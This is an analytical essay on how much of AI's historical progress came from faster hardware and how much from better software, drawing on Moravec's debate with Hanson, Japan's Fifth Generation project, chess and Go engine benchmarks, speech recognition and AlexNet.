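"About 1 MIPS" is a loose description, because the PDP-1 ran at only an eighth of that speed and the typical AI machine was about 17 times as fast by 1986. The freeze is much clearer from 1968 onwards. Over the next 18 years, the typical machine's speed only tripled, while its price, adjusted for inflation, fell about 155-fold. The gap between typical AI machines and the fastest computers also widened, from about 11-fold between the PDP-1 and Atlas to about 400-fold between the Sun-3 and the Cray-2.

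To connect speed with ability, Moravec drew up a ladder for computer vision, based on thirty years of experiments:

| Speed | What a vision program could do in real time | Moravec's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Early vision experiments |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
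| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs for picking parts out of a bin |

Nobody had 10,000 MIPS for this work in 1998. Moravec inferred the last row from programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS. An hour at that speed is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000 MIPS machine would execute in under four seconds. The method already existed and needed only a faster computer. Moravec's own robot of 1980, the Stanford Cart, was similarly limited by computing speed. It used stereoscopic vision to navigate an obstacle course and needed five hours to cover 30 metres.

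Theorem proving is another example. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. A 1 MIPS machine with enough memory would have needed nearly five years. Such a run was possible, but no sensible researcher would have started it without knowing whether it would find anything.

These cases support Moravec's view well, but he also describes one that supports the other side. In the 1980s his laboratory developed a way to turn noisy sensor readings into a map. The program divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and, for each cell, added up the evidence that something was in it. This worked well for flat maps, but three-dimensional maps contain a thousand times as much detail and for years seemed to need too much computing. In 1992 the laboratory found tricks that cut the computation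 required a hundredfold. By 2000 the program could process more than one camera view per second at 1,000 MIPS, instead of the 100,000 MIPS it would have needed without the tricks.

Moravec's desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS in 1992, so hardware improved about 50-fold over the same eight years. Better methods therefore contributed slightly more to this program's improvement than faster computers did. The ladder lists the computer speed at which each ability arrived, but not the improvements in programs that made that speed sufficient.

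Some of the advances of the 1990s could also have come from data. Moravec's example in speech is Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It recognised several thousand words from any English speaker, using a 15 MIPS workstation and another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. A researcher in 1980 would have lacked both the computer and the recordings.

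### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress depends on the median computer or the largest. If it depends on the largest, the thirty-year plateau Moravec described is harder to explain, because the best computers kept improving during that time. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, a kind of supercomputer, before 1990.

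Moravec answered that AI researchers hardly ever got to use the largest machines. All the money that AI had spent on computers over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. Only a handful existed, and most belonged to the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or to the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. Even the national weather service had to use something cheaper. Chess was an exception, because manufacturers lent chess programmers their new machines while testing them for the weapons laboratories. AI work on oil exploration and spy satellite images also had large machines, so its results would be a valuable test of his theory, but he said that they were closely held secrets.

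Hanson had suggested raising the median computing power per site by firing most researchers. Moravec calculated that taking the equipment from 99 per cent of AI sites and giving it to the other 1 per cent would multiply each remaining site's computing by 100. With computers doubling in power every year, that would put those sites about seven years ahead. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent.

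Hanson replied that the lucky 1 per cent would still have ten times as much computing as before, so by Moravec's logic even this disaster would speed up progress. He asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan. Moravec answered that if someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". One hundred teraops is 100 million MIPS, his own estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, so he was conceding that researchers with enough computing for human-level AI would not automatically know how to build it. He still thought that computing power was the pacing factor under the conditions of 1998.

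A few days later he put his intuition into a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a fully supported computer. In year 1 that computer has 100 MIPS, human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, the required power arrives in about year 20. If each researcher has *k* times as much computing, it arrives log₂ *k* years earlier, because each doubling saves a year. The table shows his four cases, and its last column is the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

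| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Year the hardware suffices | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × baseline | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 × baseline | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 × baseline | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 × baseline | 14 | 140 |

Cutting the field from 1,000 researchers to ten would bring the hardware forward by only six years. The remaining ten would have to make all the discoveries that 1,000 would otherwise have made, with less than a hundredth of the total working time. Moravec did not believe they could. He wrote that progress depended on trial and error, and that luck depends "on having enough lottery tickets".

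This is a sensible answer to Hanson, but it changes the theory by making discoveries a separate input. Success now comes on the hardware date only if enough people have been looking for those discoveries. Moravec could treat computing as the pacing factor because he assumed that a field of ordinary size would find what it needed in time. He reasoned that evolution had produced intelligence through trial and error, in at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments by his estimate, and that engineers had already repeated much of that work. He did not estimate how many trials remained.

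Hanson pointed out that the model was incomplete. It would also have to specify how many trials AI needs, what each costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both machines and people, a relationship economists call a production function. He added that if hiring more people carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Presumably nobody would recommend this, since some discoveries have to build on earlier ones, which takes time however many researchers there are.

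Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec had shown that progress tracked hardware in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought progress there was limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, Moravec's examples were weak evidence about the rest of AI.

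Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying conscious thought. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of calculation and accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether acquiring all that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec never fully answered, though he agreed that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted.

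The answer to Hanson's question has turned out to be mixed. Researchers who thought that knowledge was the limit often worked on language, and networks with a great deal of computing power have since learned much of that knowledge for themselves. But they learned it from text that people had put on the internet for other reasons, which faster computers alone would not have supplied.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

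Włodzisław Duch, another of Moravec's commentators, offered Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. The project had stressed how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, he wrote, and not much had come of it. Moravec did not discuss the Japanese project in his reply, but said that scale matters more than most AI researchers think. A human brain is only a thousand times the size of a mouse's, and he estimated that the computers used for AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million.

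Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was the most deliberate attempt of the period to obtain AI by building computers for it. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent three years planning the project and in 1982 set up an institute called ICOT to run it. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reports the official budget as about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four, 21 billion for the three after that and 3.6 billion for a final year of evaluation. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and says the project employed around 100 young engineers.

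The Fifth Generation project's planners started from a theory of intelligence. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing. ICOT's researchers began with Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, Prolog can infer that Ann is Carl's grandparent. Each application of a rule is a logical inference. The plan called for a machine with about 1,000 processors that could perform 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second.

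The engineers achieved this goal or came close to it, depending on how one counts. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, written by an outside expert in 1992, puts the final machine at about 100 million inferences per second, but notes that these may not be quite the same kind of inference as in the original plan. *What is PIM?*, an ICOT description of the machine, gives a figure of about 250 million rule applications per second for a full system of 512 processors, equivalent to about 3,600 MIPS. That figure comes from a very simple test, joining two lists, so the machine was probably slower on real problems.

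Even so, this was far more than other AI researchers had. Moravec's 20 MIPS desktop of the same year was 180 times slower. By the end, ICOT had programs for legal reasoning, genetic databases and theorem proving, and reported that its parallel machines ran some problems dozens or hundreds of times faster than a single processor. But it had nothing like the thinking machines the public expected. A New York Times article of June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but few people could have run the larger programs, which needed ICOT's own machines. MITI funded two more years of work to move them to ordinary computers.

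The official evaluators were much kinder. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project an "outstanding success" because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Bibel admitted that an economist would have to call it a total failure for the time being, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero", but he expected that to change in the long run.

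Bibel's praise needs some discounting because he had shared the vision behind the project since 1979. Shapiro (1992), whose own programming language had influenced ICOT's, described the evaluation workshop as psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for its extension. Criticism from people in that position is more informative than their praise. The *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, another outside assessment, suggests that ICOT may have put too much of its effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into the knowledge-processing software that was meant to be the project's main purpose.

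The project refutes a crude version of Moravec's theory, in which any AI programme with enough MIPS will succeed. It had several thousand MIPS, and its programs remained specialised tools. But Moravec could reasonably reply that he would not have expected human-like ability from ICOT's machine, because he estimates that a human brain has about 28,000 times as much computing power. He could also reply that the machine was only ready near the end of the project. The researchers spent most of the decade building it, which tested their engineering thoroughly but left little time to test what fast hardware could do for AI.

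### Strategic Computing, Lisp machines and the Connection Machine

The Japanese announcement alarmed the United States, and the Defense Department responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion. The initiative paid for chips and parallel computers as well as research on vision, speech and expert systems. According to the article that Watkins reproduces, its planned products included tanks that could navigate on their own.

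DARPA's project produced no such tank, possibly because the computers of the time were too slow. By Moravec's estimate, following a road takes about 100 MIPS, which robot researchers did not have until the mid-1990s. He recalled that mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country by 1998. If he is right, DARPA chose a feasible goal about ten years too early. Of the period's failures, this one fits his theory best, but the programs for following roads also improved in the meantime, so it does not show how much of the progress came from hardware.

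Lisp machines were a smaller, mostly commercial bet on special hardware. McCarthy had invented the programming language Lisp in the late 1950s, and it became the standard language of American AI. Ordinary computers ran it slowly, so researchers at MIT designed workstations with processors suited to it. Around 1980 some of them founded two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell the machines, which cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. By the late 1980s a cheaper general-purpose workstation could run Lisp about as well, and the market collapsed. This is a weak test of Moravec's theory, because a Lisp machine was more convenient than an ordinary computer but nowhere near a hundred times faster.

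The Connection Machine was supposed to provide that kind of increase. Its manufacturer, Thinking Machines, linked thousands of very simple processors in a grid so they could all work at once. The company gave several 4,096-processor machines of its second model, the CM-2, to a handful of AI laboratories. Moravec spent a sabbatical at the company in 1992 and tried to run his robot-mapping program on one.

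He tried it half a dozen ways. The program had to combine two grids, one of sensor readings and one representing the room, and realign them repeatedly. Each time, the processors had to pass data to one another, which was slow. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the CM-2, or about a hundredth of a MIPS per processor. Two of his 20 MIPS desktop computers would have done as well, at much lower cost and without the odd programming. He says that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories saw very little use. The later CM-5 would have suited them better, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars.

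This answers Hanson's point about Connection Machines, since a few AI researchers had access to a supercomputer without getting a supercomputer's speed from it. It also shows a weakness in MIPS, the unit Moravec used. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, had warned that MIPS may be of little use for comparing very different computers. Moravec replied that the standard tests usually agree to within a factor of two. That may be true of ordinary single-processor machines, but the useful speed of a parallel machine depends heavily on the program.

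Special hardware also had to compete with ordinary computers that kept getting faster. Moravec says robotics researchers wasted a lot of effort on cheap special-purpose machines for vision. It took about five years to get the hardware and its software working, and by then a general-purpose computer could supply the same power for less. In the 1980s computers doubled in power every 18 months, or tenfold in five years, so a special machine had to start with at least a tenfold advantage to match ordinary computers by the time it was ready. The *ICOT Evaluation Report* acknowledges a similar criticism of the Fifth Generation, that it naively tried to leap past ordinary microprocessors whose performance rose every year.

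### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says that a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She considers neural networks the most striking example of an idea that lost. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers took decades to accept that networks with many layers were promising. She attributes much of the delay to researchers having the wrong kind of computer.

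Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which consists of a huge number of simple multiplications and additions that a computer can do in any order. An ordinary processor of the period handled instructions one after another and fetched its data from memory through a single channel, so it spent much of its time waiting for data. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers developed for drawing images in video games and films, does many simple calculations at the same time. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs were also good for training neural networks. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with a few GPUs.

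Parallel machines existed in the 1980s, but Hooker says that most of those built, including the Connection Machine and the Fifth Generation computers, favoured logic programming and were poorly suited to neural networks. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. The programming languages Lisp and Prolog also favoured logic. They were convenient for expressing logical rules but awkward for neural networks, so neural network researchers generally had to use lower-level languages.

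She is clearly right about the Fifth Generation, whose processors had special instructions for ICOT's logic language. The Connection Machine fits her account less well. Moravec found it very good for cellular automata, in which each cell of a grid updates according to its neighbours, and for the numerical methods engineers use to calculate stresses in structures. Both involve regular calculations on grids of numbers and have little to do with logic. He had difficulty with the machine because data moved slowly between processors, which would also have affected some ways of running a neural network but not others.

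The cat experiments also weaken Hooker's claim somewhat, because Google got its network to work on ordinary processors by using 16,000 cores. Unsuitable hardware therefore made neural networks very expensive rather than impossible. Much of the lottery then depends on how much useful computing a researcher can afford, which is close to what Moravec said. Hooker adds to this by showing that the amount differs between methods, even on the same machine. A computer that is fast for logic may be slow for learning, so a single MIPS figure for "AI" in 1985 leaves out this difference.

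Hooker's argument about hardware does not explain why logic programming disappointed, since engineers in Tokyo spent a decade designing machines, languages and an operating system around it. She writes that a breakthrough usually needs several things to go right and that a single missing one can prevent it. Logic programming had the hardware, and the missing piece was most likely a practical way to acquire the knowledge that its rules were supposed to contain.

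Hooker admits that it is hard to say whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but a rough estimate is possible for neural networks on the machines of that period. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. ICOT's machine, at 3.6 billion instructions per second, would have needed more than four years to train it, even if each instruction had done one useful floating-point operation and no processor had waited for data. In practice it would have taken much longer, and there was no collection of a million labelled photographs to train on. Much smaller networks were feasible, since LeCun's convolutional networks were already recognising handwritten digits on weaker computers. A Fifth Generation project that had chosen neural networks might have produced good handwriting recognition by 1992, but not the results of 2012.

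## Chess and other tasks measured over decades

Old chess programs can easily be rerun on different machines, unlike the Fifth Generation project. The rules of chess have not changed, many old programs survive, and the same rating scale covers programs from 1980 and from 2020. No such comparison exists for most of AI, but in chess an experimenter can run an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one, and see how much of the improvement came from the hardware and how much from the software.

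The scale is called Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. A chess master has a rating of about 2,200. Garry Kasparov's was about 2,850.

### What faster machines buy

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and estimates who is winning in each position it reaches. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) points out that if each side always had ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead, 1,000,000. Real programs skip many pointless branches. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that a computer needs six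 times the speed to look one turn further.

Ken Thompson measured how much that extra turn improves play. He and Joe Condon had built the chess computer Belle at Bell Laboratories. By 1980 it examined 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In 1983 it became the first machine to reach master level, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*.

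In the late 1970s or early 1980s, Ken Thompson had copies of Belle play 20-game matches, changing only how far ahead each copy looked. A copy that looked three turns ahead scored 4 points out of 20 against one that looked four ahead, which implies a gap of about 240 rating points. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each extra turn added about 200 points. The gain started to shrink above 2,000, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980. If looking one turn further ahead requires six times the speed and adds 200 points, each doubling of speed adds about 77.

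IBM's engineers used a similar rule to plan Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues report that the engineers expected 200 rating points from every tenfold increase in speed. Deep Blue used 480 special chess processors to search 200 million positions per second, 1,250 times Belle's rate. By the engineers' rule, that increase is worth about 620 points. Added to a master's rating of 2,200, it gives 2,820, which is close to Kasparov's rating.

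This does not settle the question in favour of hardware, because dividing the rise in ratings by the rise in speed attributes to hardware any gains that came from better chess programs between 1980 and 1997. Levy and Newborn had made a similar calculation for 1978 to 1989, and found that ratings rose 200 points for each extra turn that faster hardware allowed. Grace objects that this would require roughly no progress in software, which she finds implausible. Belle's results also suggest that an extra turn was worth less than 200 points by then.

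### Old programs on new machines, and new programs on old ones

In 2014 Albert Silver, a chess software designer, heard two strong players claim that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. He tested this by running a new program, Komodo 8, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo 8 won 5–1 (Silver 2014, *Komodo 8*).

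Six games is a small sample, and Silver was writing for ChessBase, a company that sold Komodo. Deep Shredder may also have been unable to make full use of a much newer processor. But the phone should have lost heavily if the two players had been right.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, could examine. He then ran about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs. He estimated that Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). An ordinary desktop computer with a 486 chip could run about 70 MIPS in 1994, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

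Desktop programs took much longer to surpass the best human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year when the best rating on the Swedish computer chess list passed the highest human rating. Hippke estimated that the gap between Stockfish and the desktop programs of each period was, at its widest, slightly more than ten years of hardware, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. He did not use a real 486 or limit the memory to what an old machine would have had, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

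For chess, this partly supports McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. In theory, the 150 MIPS Cray-1 of 1977 could have played at Kasparov's level with the right program and enough memory, but the 1 MIPS machines in AI laboratories could not have. Hippke also found that modern software has less of an advantage on very slow computers, where no program can do much.

Testing an old program on a new computer is harder. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a match on a modern machine between a current version of Stockfish and Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version and found that the older one needed 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop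 processors became eight times as fast.

In terms of effective compute, A rose 32-fold and C rose eightfold, so software accounts for five of the eight doublings and hardware for three. The shares are different when measured in rating points. Eight times the computing raised the old version's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap on an independent rating list, but only 30 per cent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing its versions against one another, a method that exaggerates the differences. Hippke tested only very fast games, and extra computing may raise ratings less in slow ones.

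In *Some fun with Komodo 8*, the hobbyist Laskos compared chess programs over a longer interval. The table shows how much more computing power each older program needed, and how often software efficiency must have doubled to account for the difference.

| Older program | Newer program | Advantage the older one needed | Doubling time of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder 6 (2002) | Komodo 8 (2014) | About 80 times | 1.9 years |
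| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | More than 50 times | Under 1.5 years |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | 32 times | 1.6 years |

In the Stockfish test, hardware speed doubled only every 2.7 years, so eight years of programming improved play about as much as 13 years of hardware progress. These are rough figures from amateurs, but they are fairly consistent.

Comparisons of old and new chess programs may overstate how much programmers achieved. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Christiano (2021) pointed out that people write programs for the computers they have, so a 2021 program is good at using a 2021 computer. Measuring how much computing an old program needs to match it therefore captures both better software and software better suited to big machines. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a test that would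 also measure how little computing the new program needs to match the old one running on a computer of its own time.

In Hippke's later measurements, the relative importance of hardware and software varied greatly with the level of play. Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Modern software could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computing Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of Fritz's computing by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware had therefore improved much more than software at that level of play. Software looks more important at the level of the best programs of 2015, because a program like Fritz could not reach that level with any practical amount of computing. The results differ because chess software is partly a scale-dependent innovation.

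### Grace's estimate

Grace looked at game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (such as scheduling), machine learning, and satisfiability (determining whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true). Where the hardware had changed, she subtracted its estimated effect. She concluded that gains from software had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, or about a third to a half of the total.

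Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. Users of chess forums said that doubling a computer's speed was worth 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware supplied 30 of the 50 points a year. But when the Swedish list changed computers in 2008, Grace could attribute at most 30 points to the doubling of processor speed, which would put hardware's contribution at 15 points a year or less. She describes the estimates as very noisy, and "about half" is a fair summary of hardware's share.

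Even a careful rating list can mix the effects of better programs and faster computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate. Grace noticed that a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead just as the list moved to faster computers.

Grace's other evidence varies in quality. In satisfiability competitions, performance improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year, more slowly than hardware. But one researcher who wanted to illustrate fast progress reported a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. According to a government report written to support a case for more simulation funding, better methods sped up one kind of physics simulation by a factor of ten million between 1970 and 1995, while faster computers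 contributed a factor of a thousand. Grace warned that such examples are probably optimistic, so her upper figure deserves less trust than her lower one. A later forecast of human-level AI nevertheless used her estimates, and AI Impacts notes that those estimates have not kept up with developments since 2013.

### Thompson and colleagues' estimate

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power for five tasks. For each task, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, and reported how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

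| Task | Data points | Change with ten times the computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | Drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

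They concluded that in most of these tasks, computing power had mattered at least as much as everything else combined. The 88 per cent figure for chess seems to contradict Grace, since it is much more than half.

The two figures measure different things. "Variation explained" measures how closely the points lie to the line. Suppose that faster hardware adds 20 rating points every year, better programming adds another 20, and computing power grows tenfold every seven years. Ratings then rise by 280 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Every point lies on the line, and computing power "explains" 100 per cent of the variation, although faster hardware caused only half the gain.

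Thompson and colleagues had no separate measure of software, so their analysis attributes any steady improvement in programs to computing. They attribute to computing about 34 of the 37.6 points a year that chess programs gained in their data. They partly acknowledge the problem, writing that their figure covers computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also measure chess computing in positions per second, so rewriting a program to examine positions faster on the same machine counts as extra computing power.

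The percentages also depend on the scale, although changing the scale cannot change what caused the programs to improve. Using the logarithm of the rating instead of the rating itself raises the share attributed to computing from 49 to 63 per cent for Go and lowers it from 88 to 80 per cent for chess.

They defend the causal reading by pointing out that engineers in these fields test whether more computing power helps, and that organisations have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Both are good evidence that computing power helps, but not that it caused 88 per cent of the gain.

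Weather forecasting is the paper's most convincing case because the mechanism is clear. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their size in all three dimensions requires eight times the calculation. The European forecasting centre shrank its blocks from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which it could not have done without vastly more computing. But satellite observations also improved over those years, and the regression's estimate of computing's effect includes the effect of those improvements.

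The figures for protein folding and oil are much weaker. About 200 papers on protein folding provided usable computing figures for only five programs. The figure for one of these, DeepMind's AlphaFold, was a guess based on another program. For oil, the team had meant to study four companies but had good enough data for only one.

For chess, the cross-tests are better evidence than either study because they change the program while keeping computing power fixed. They suggest that software contributed about half of the gain in recent decades, or somewhat more, which is closer to Grace's figure.

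### Speech recognition

Researchers have long measured speech recognition by the percentage of words a program gets wrong. The causes of progress are harder to separate than in chess because better methods, more data and faster machines arrived together.

In the 1970s, researchers began to replace hand-written rules about speech with hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of words, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. The program estimates the probabilities from recordings, then searches for the sequence of words most likely to have produced a given recording. More recordings improve the estimates but require more computation, so the method, the data and the computer each made the others more useful.

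Researchers could measure the effect of data by keeping the method fixed. Grace cites two studies of programs that transcribed broadcast news, in which the error rate fell by about the same amount each time the quantity of recordings grew by a given factor. Roger Moore, a speech researcher, extrapolated this trend in 2003 and estimated that errors would disappear at between 600,000 and 10 million hours. OpenAI's Whisper, trained in 2022 on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, still makes mistakes.

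In 2012 Moore thought progress was levelling off, with programs still getting 20 to 50 per cent of the words wrong in ordinary conversation. Researchers were already replacing parts of the old models with neural networks, and in 2016 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent on recorded telephone calls, about the same as professional transcribers. Progress had levelled off for the methods Moore was looking at, but this was weak evidence of what a different method could do with more data and faster chips.

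### How far these tasks represent AI

These tasks are unusual because people could score them, which is why they all have long records. One critic of Christiano's proposal argued that a problem has a long, consistent history only if progress on it was slow. If a single paper makes an impossible problem easy, there is no forty-year series to analyse. Collections of long series will therefore contain many small refinements and few big conceptual insights, whatever the balance in AI as a whole.

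Scores can also make progress look broader than it is. Grace notes that it is easier to measure how well a program transcribes news broadcasts than the range of situations in which it works. She expects progress on well-defined measures to overstate the progress people care about.

Another weakness of the cross-tests is that they count improvements as software even when people needed fast computers to find them. A change to a chess program that is worth 3 rating points raises its expected score against the old version from 50 to 50.4 per cent, and telling that apart from luck takes tens of thousands of games. Stockfish's developers play that many on computers lent by volunteers, and they have kept a long series of such small improvements. A Cray-1 might have been fast enough to run Stockfish 8, but programmers in 1977 could not have developed it in this way.

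Fast chips also let image recognition researchers try far more ideas. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, LeCun attributed the 2012 ImageNet victory of Hinton's team to a very efficient program for GPUs. The program let the team train a network in about a week, so they could spend eight months trying out various tricks.

### Go

For three decades, Go programs improved by about one stone, the unit of handicap in Go, a year. Until 2006 progress was slow, and even average amateurs could beat the programs. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many partly random games from the current position to the end and favours the moves that win most often. This method was new, and it could also make good use of extra computing. In tests that Grace reports, doubling the number of these games gave a program roughly a 65 per cent chance of beating its unchanged copy,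 though the benefit shrank as the number of games grew.

In 2013, when Grace wrote, the best Go programs played at the level of strong amateurs. Two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. The astrophysicist Piet Hut had said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo kept the tree search of earlier programs but added neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

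Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo also had about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. They calculated this from 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times as powerful, but had to guess how to count AlphaGo's specialised chips. The figure covers only the computing used to play, not the computing DeepMind used to train the networks.

That omission matters more with later programs. According to a commenter on Christiano's proposal, the free Go program KataGo plays like a strong amateur on a single processor core, even when it examines only one line of play per move. Older programs could not reach that level on large clusters of computers. Judged by the computing used during a game, this is an enormous improvement in software. But training KataGo took a huge amount of computation, and the commenter gave most of the credit to hardware that made such training practical,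 since the search methods were fairly old.

Hippke estimates that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, can reach a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 1990s Pentium, although Stockfish 8 needs only about half as much computing to reach the same rating. This comparison excludes Leela's training, which would have been impractically slow on any computer of the 1990s.

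## What happened when neural networks were made larger

### AlexNet

Leela Chess Zero and KataGo depend on a scale of training that nobody attempted before the 2010s, when researchers began to build neural networks far larger than those of the 1980s and 1990s. The 2012 ImageNet contest persuaded most of them to do so. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, with five guesses for each picture. For AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all five guesses were wrong on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on features designed by people.

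Most of AlexNet's design was more than twenty years old. Hinton and his colleagues had made the case for backpropagation in 1986, and by 1989 LeCun had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, a deeper version of LeCun's network.

The newer parts of AlexNet were fairly modest. It used rectified linear units, which Hinton recommends in his list of past mistakes. In the team's test, a small network with these units learned about six times as fast as one with S-shaped units. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. This prevents the network from depending on any one unit and makes it less likely to memorise its examples.

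Hardware and data had changed much more, as a comparison with LeCun's 1989 network shows. The amounts of arithmetic are rough estimates. Training takes about six operations per connection for each example, two to calculate the output and four to work out the corrections.

| | LeCun's network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | About 6,000 |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | About 165 |
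| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | About 2 |
| Arithmetic (FLOP) | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | About 8 million |

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two GPUs that did about four million times as many operations per second as LeCun's workstation. Hinton's claim that the computers of the 1980s were millions of times too slow is therefore about right if he meant too slow for AlexNet.

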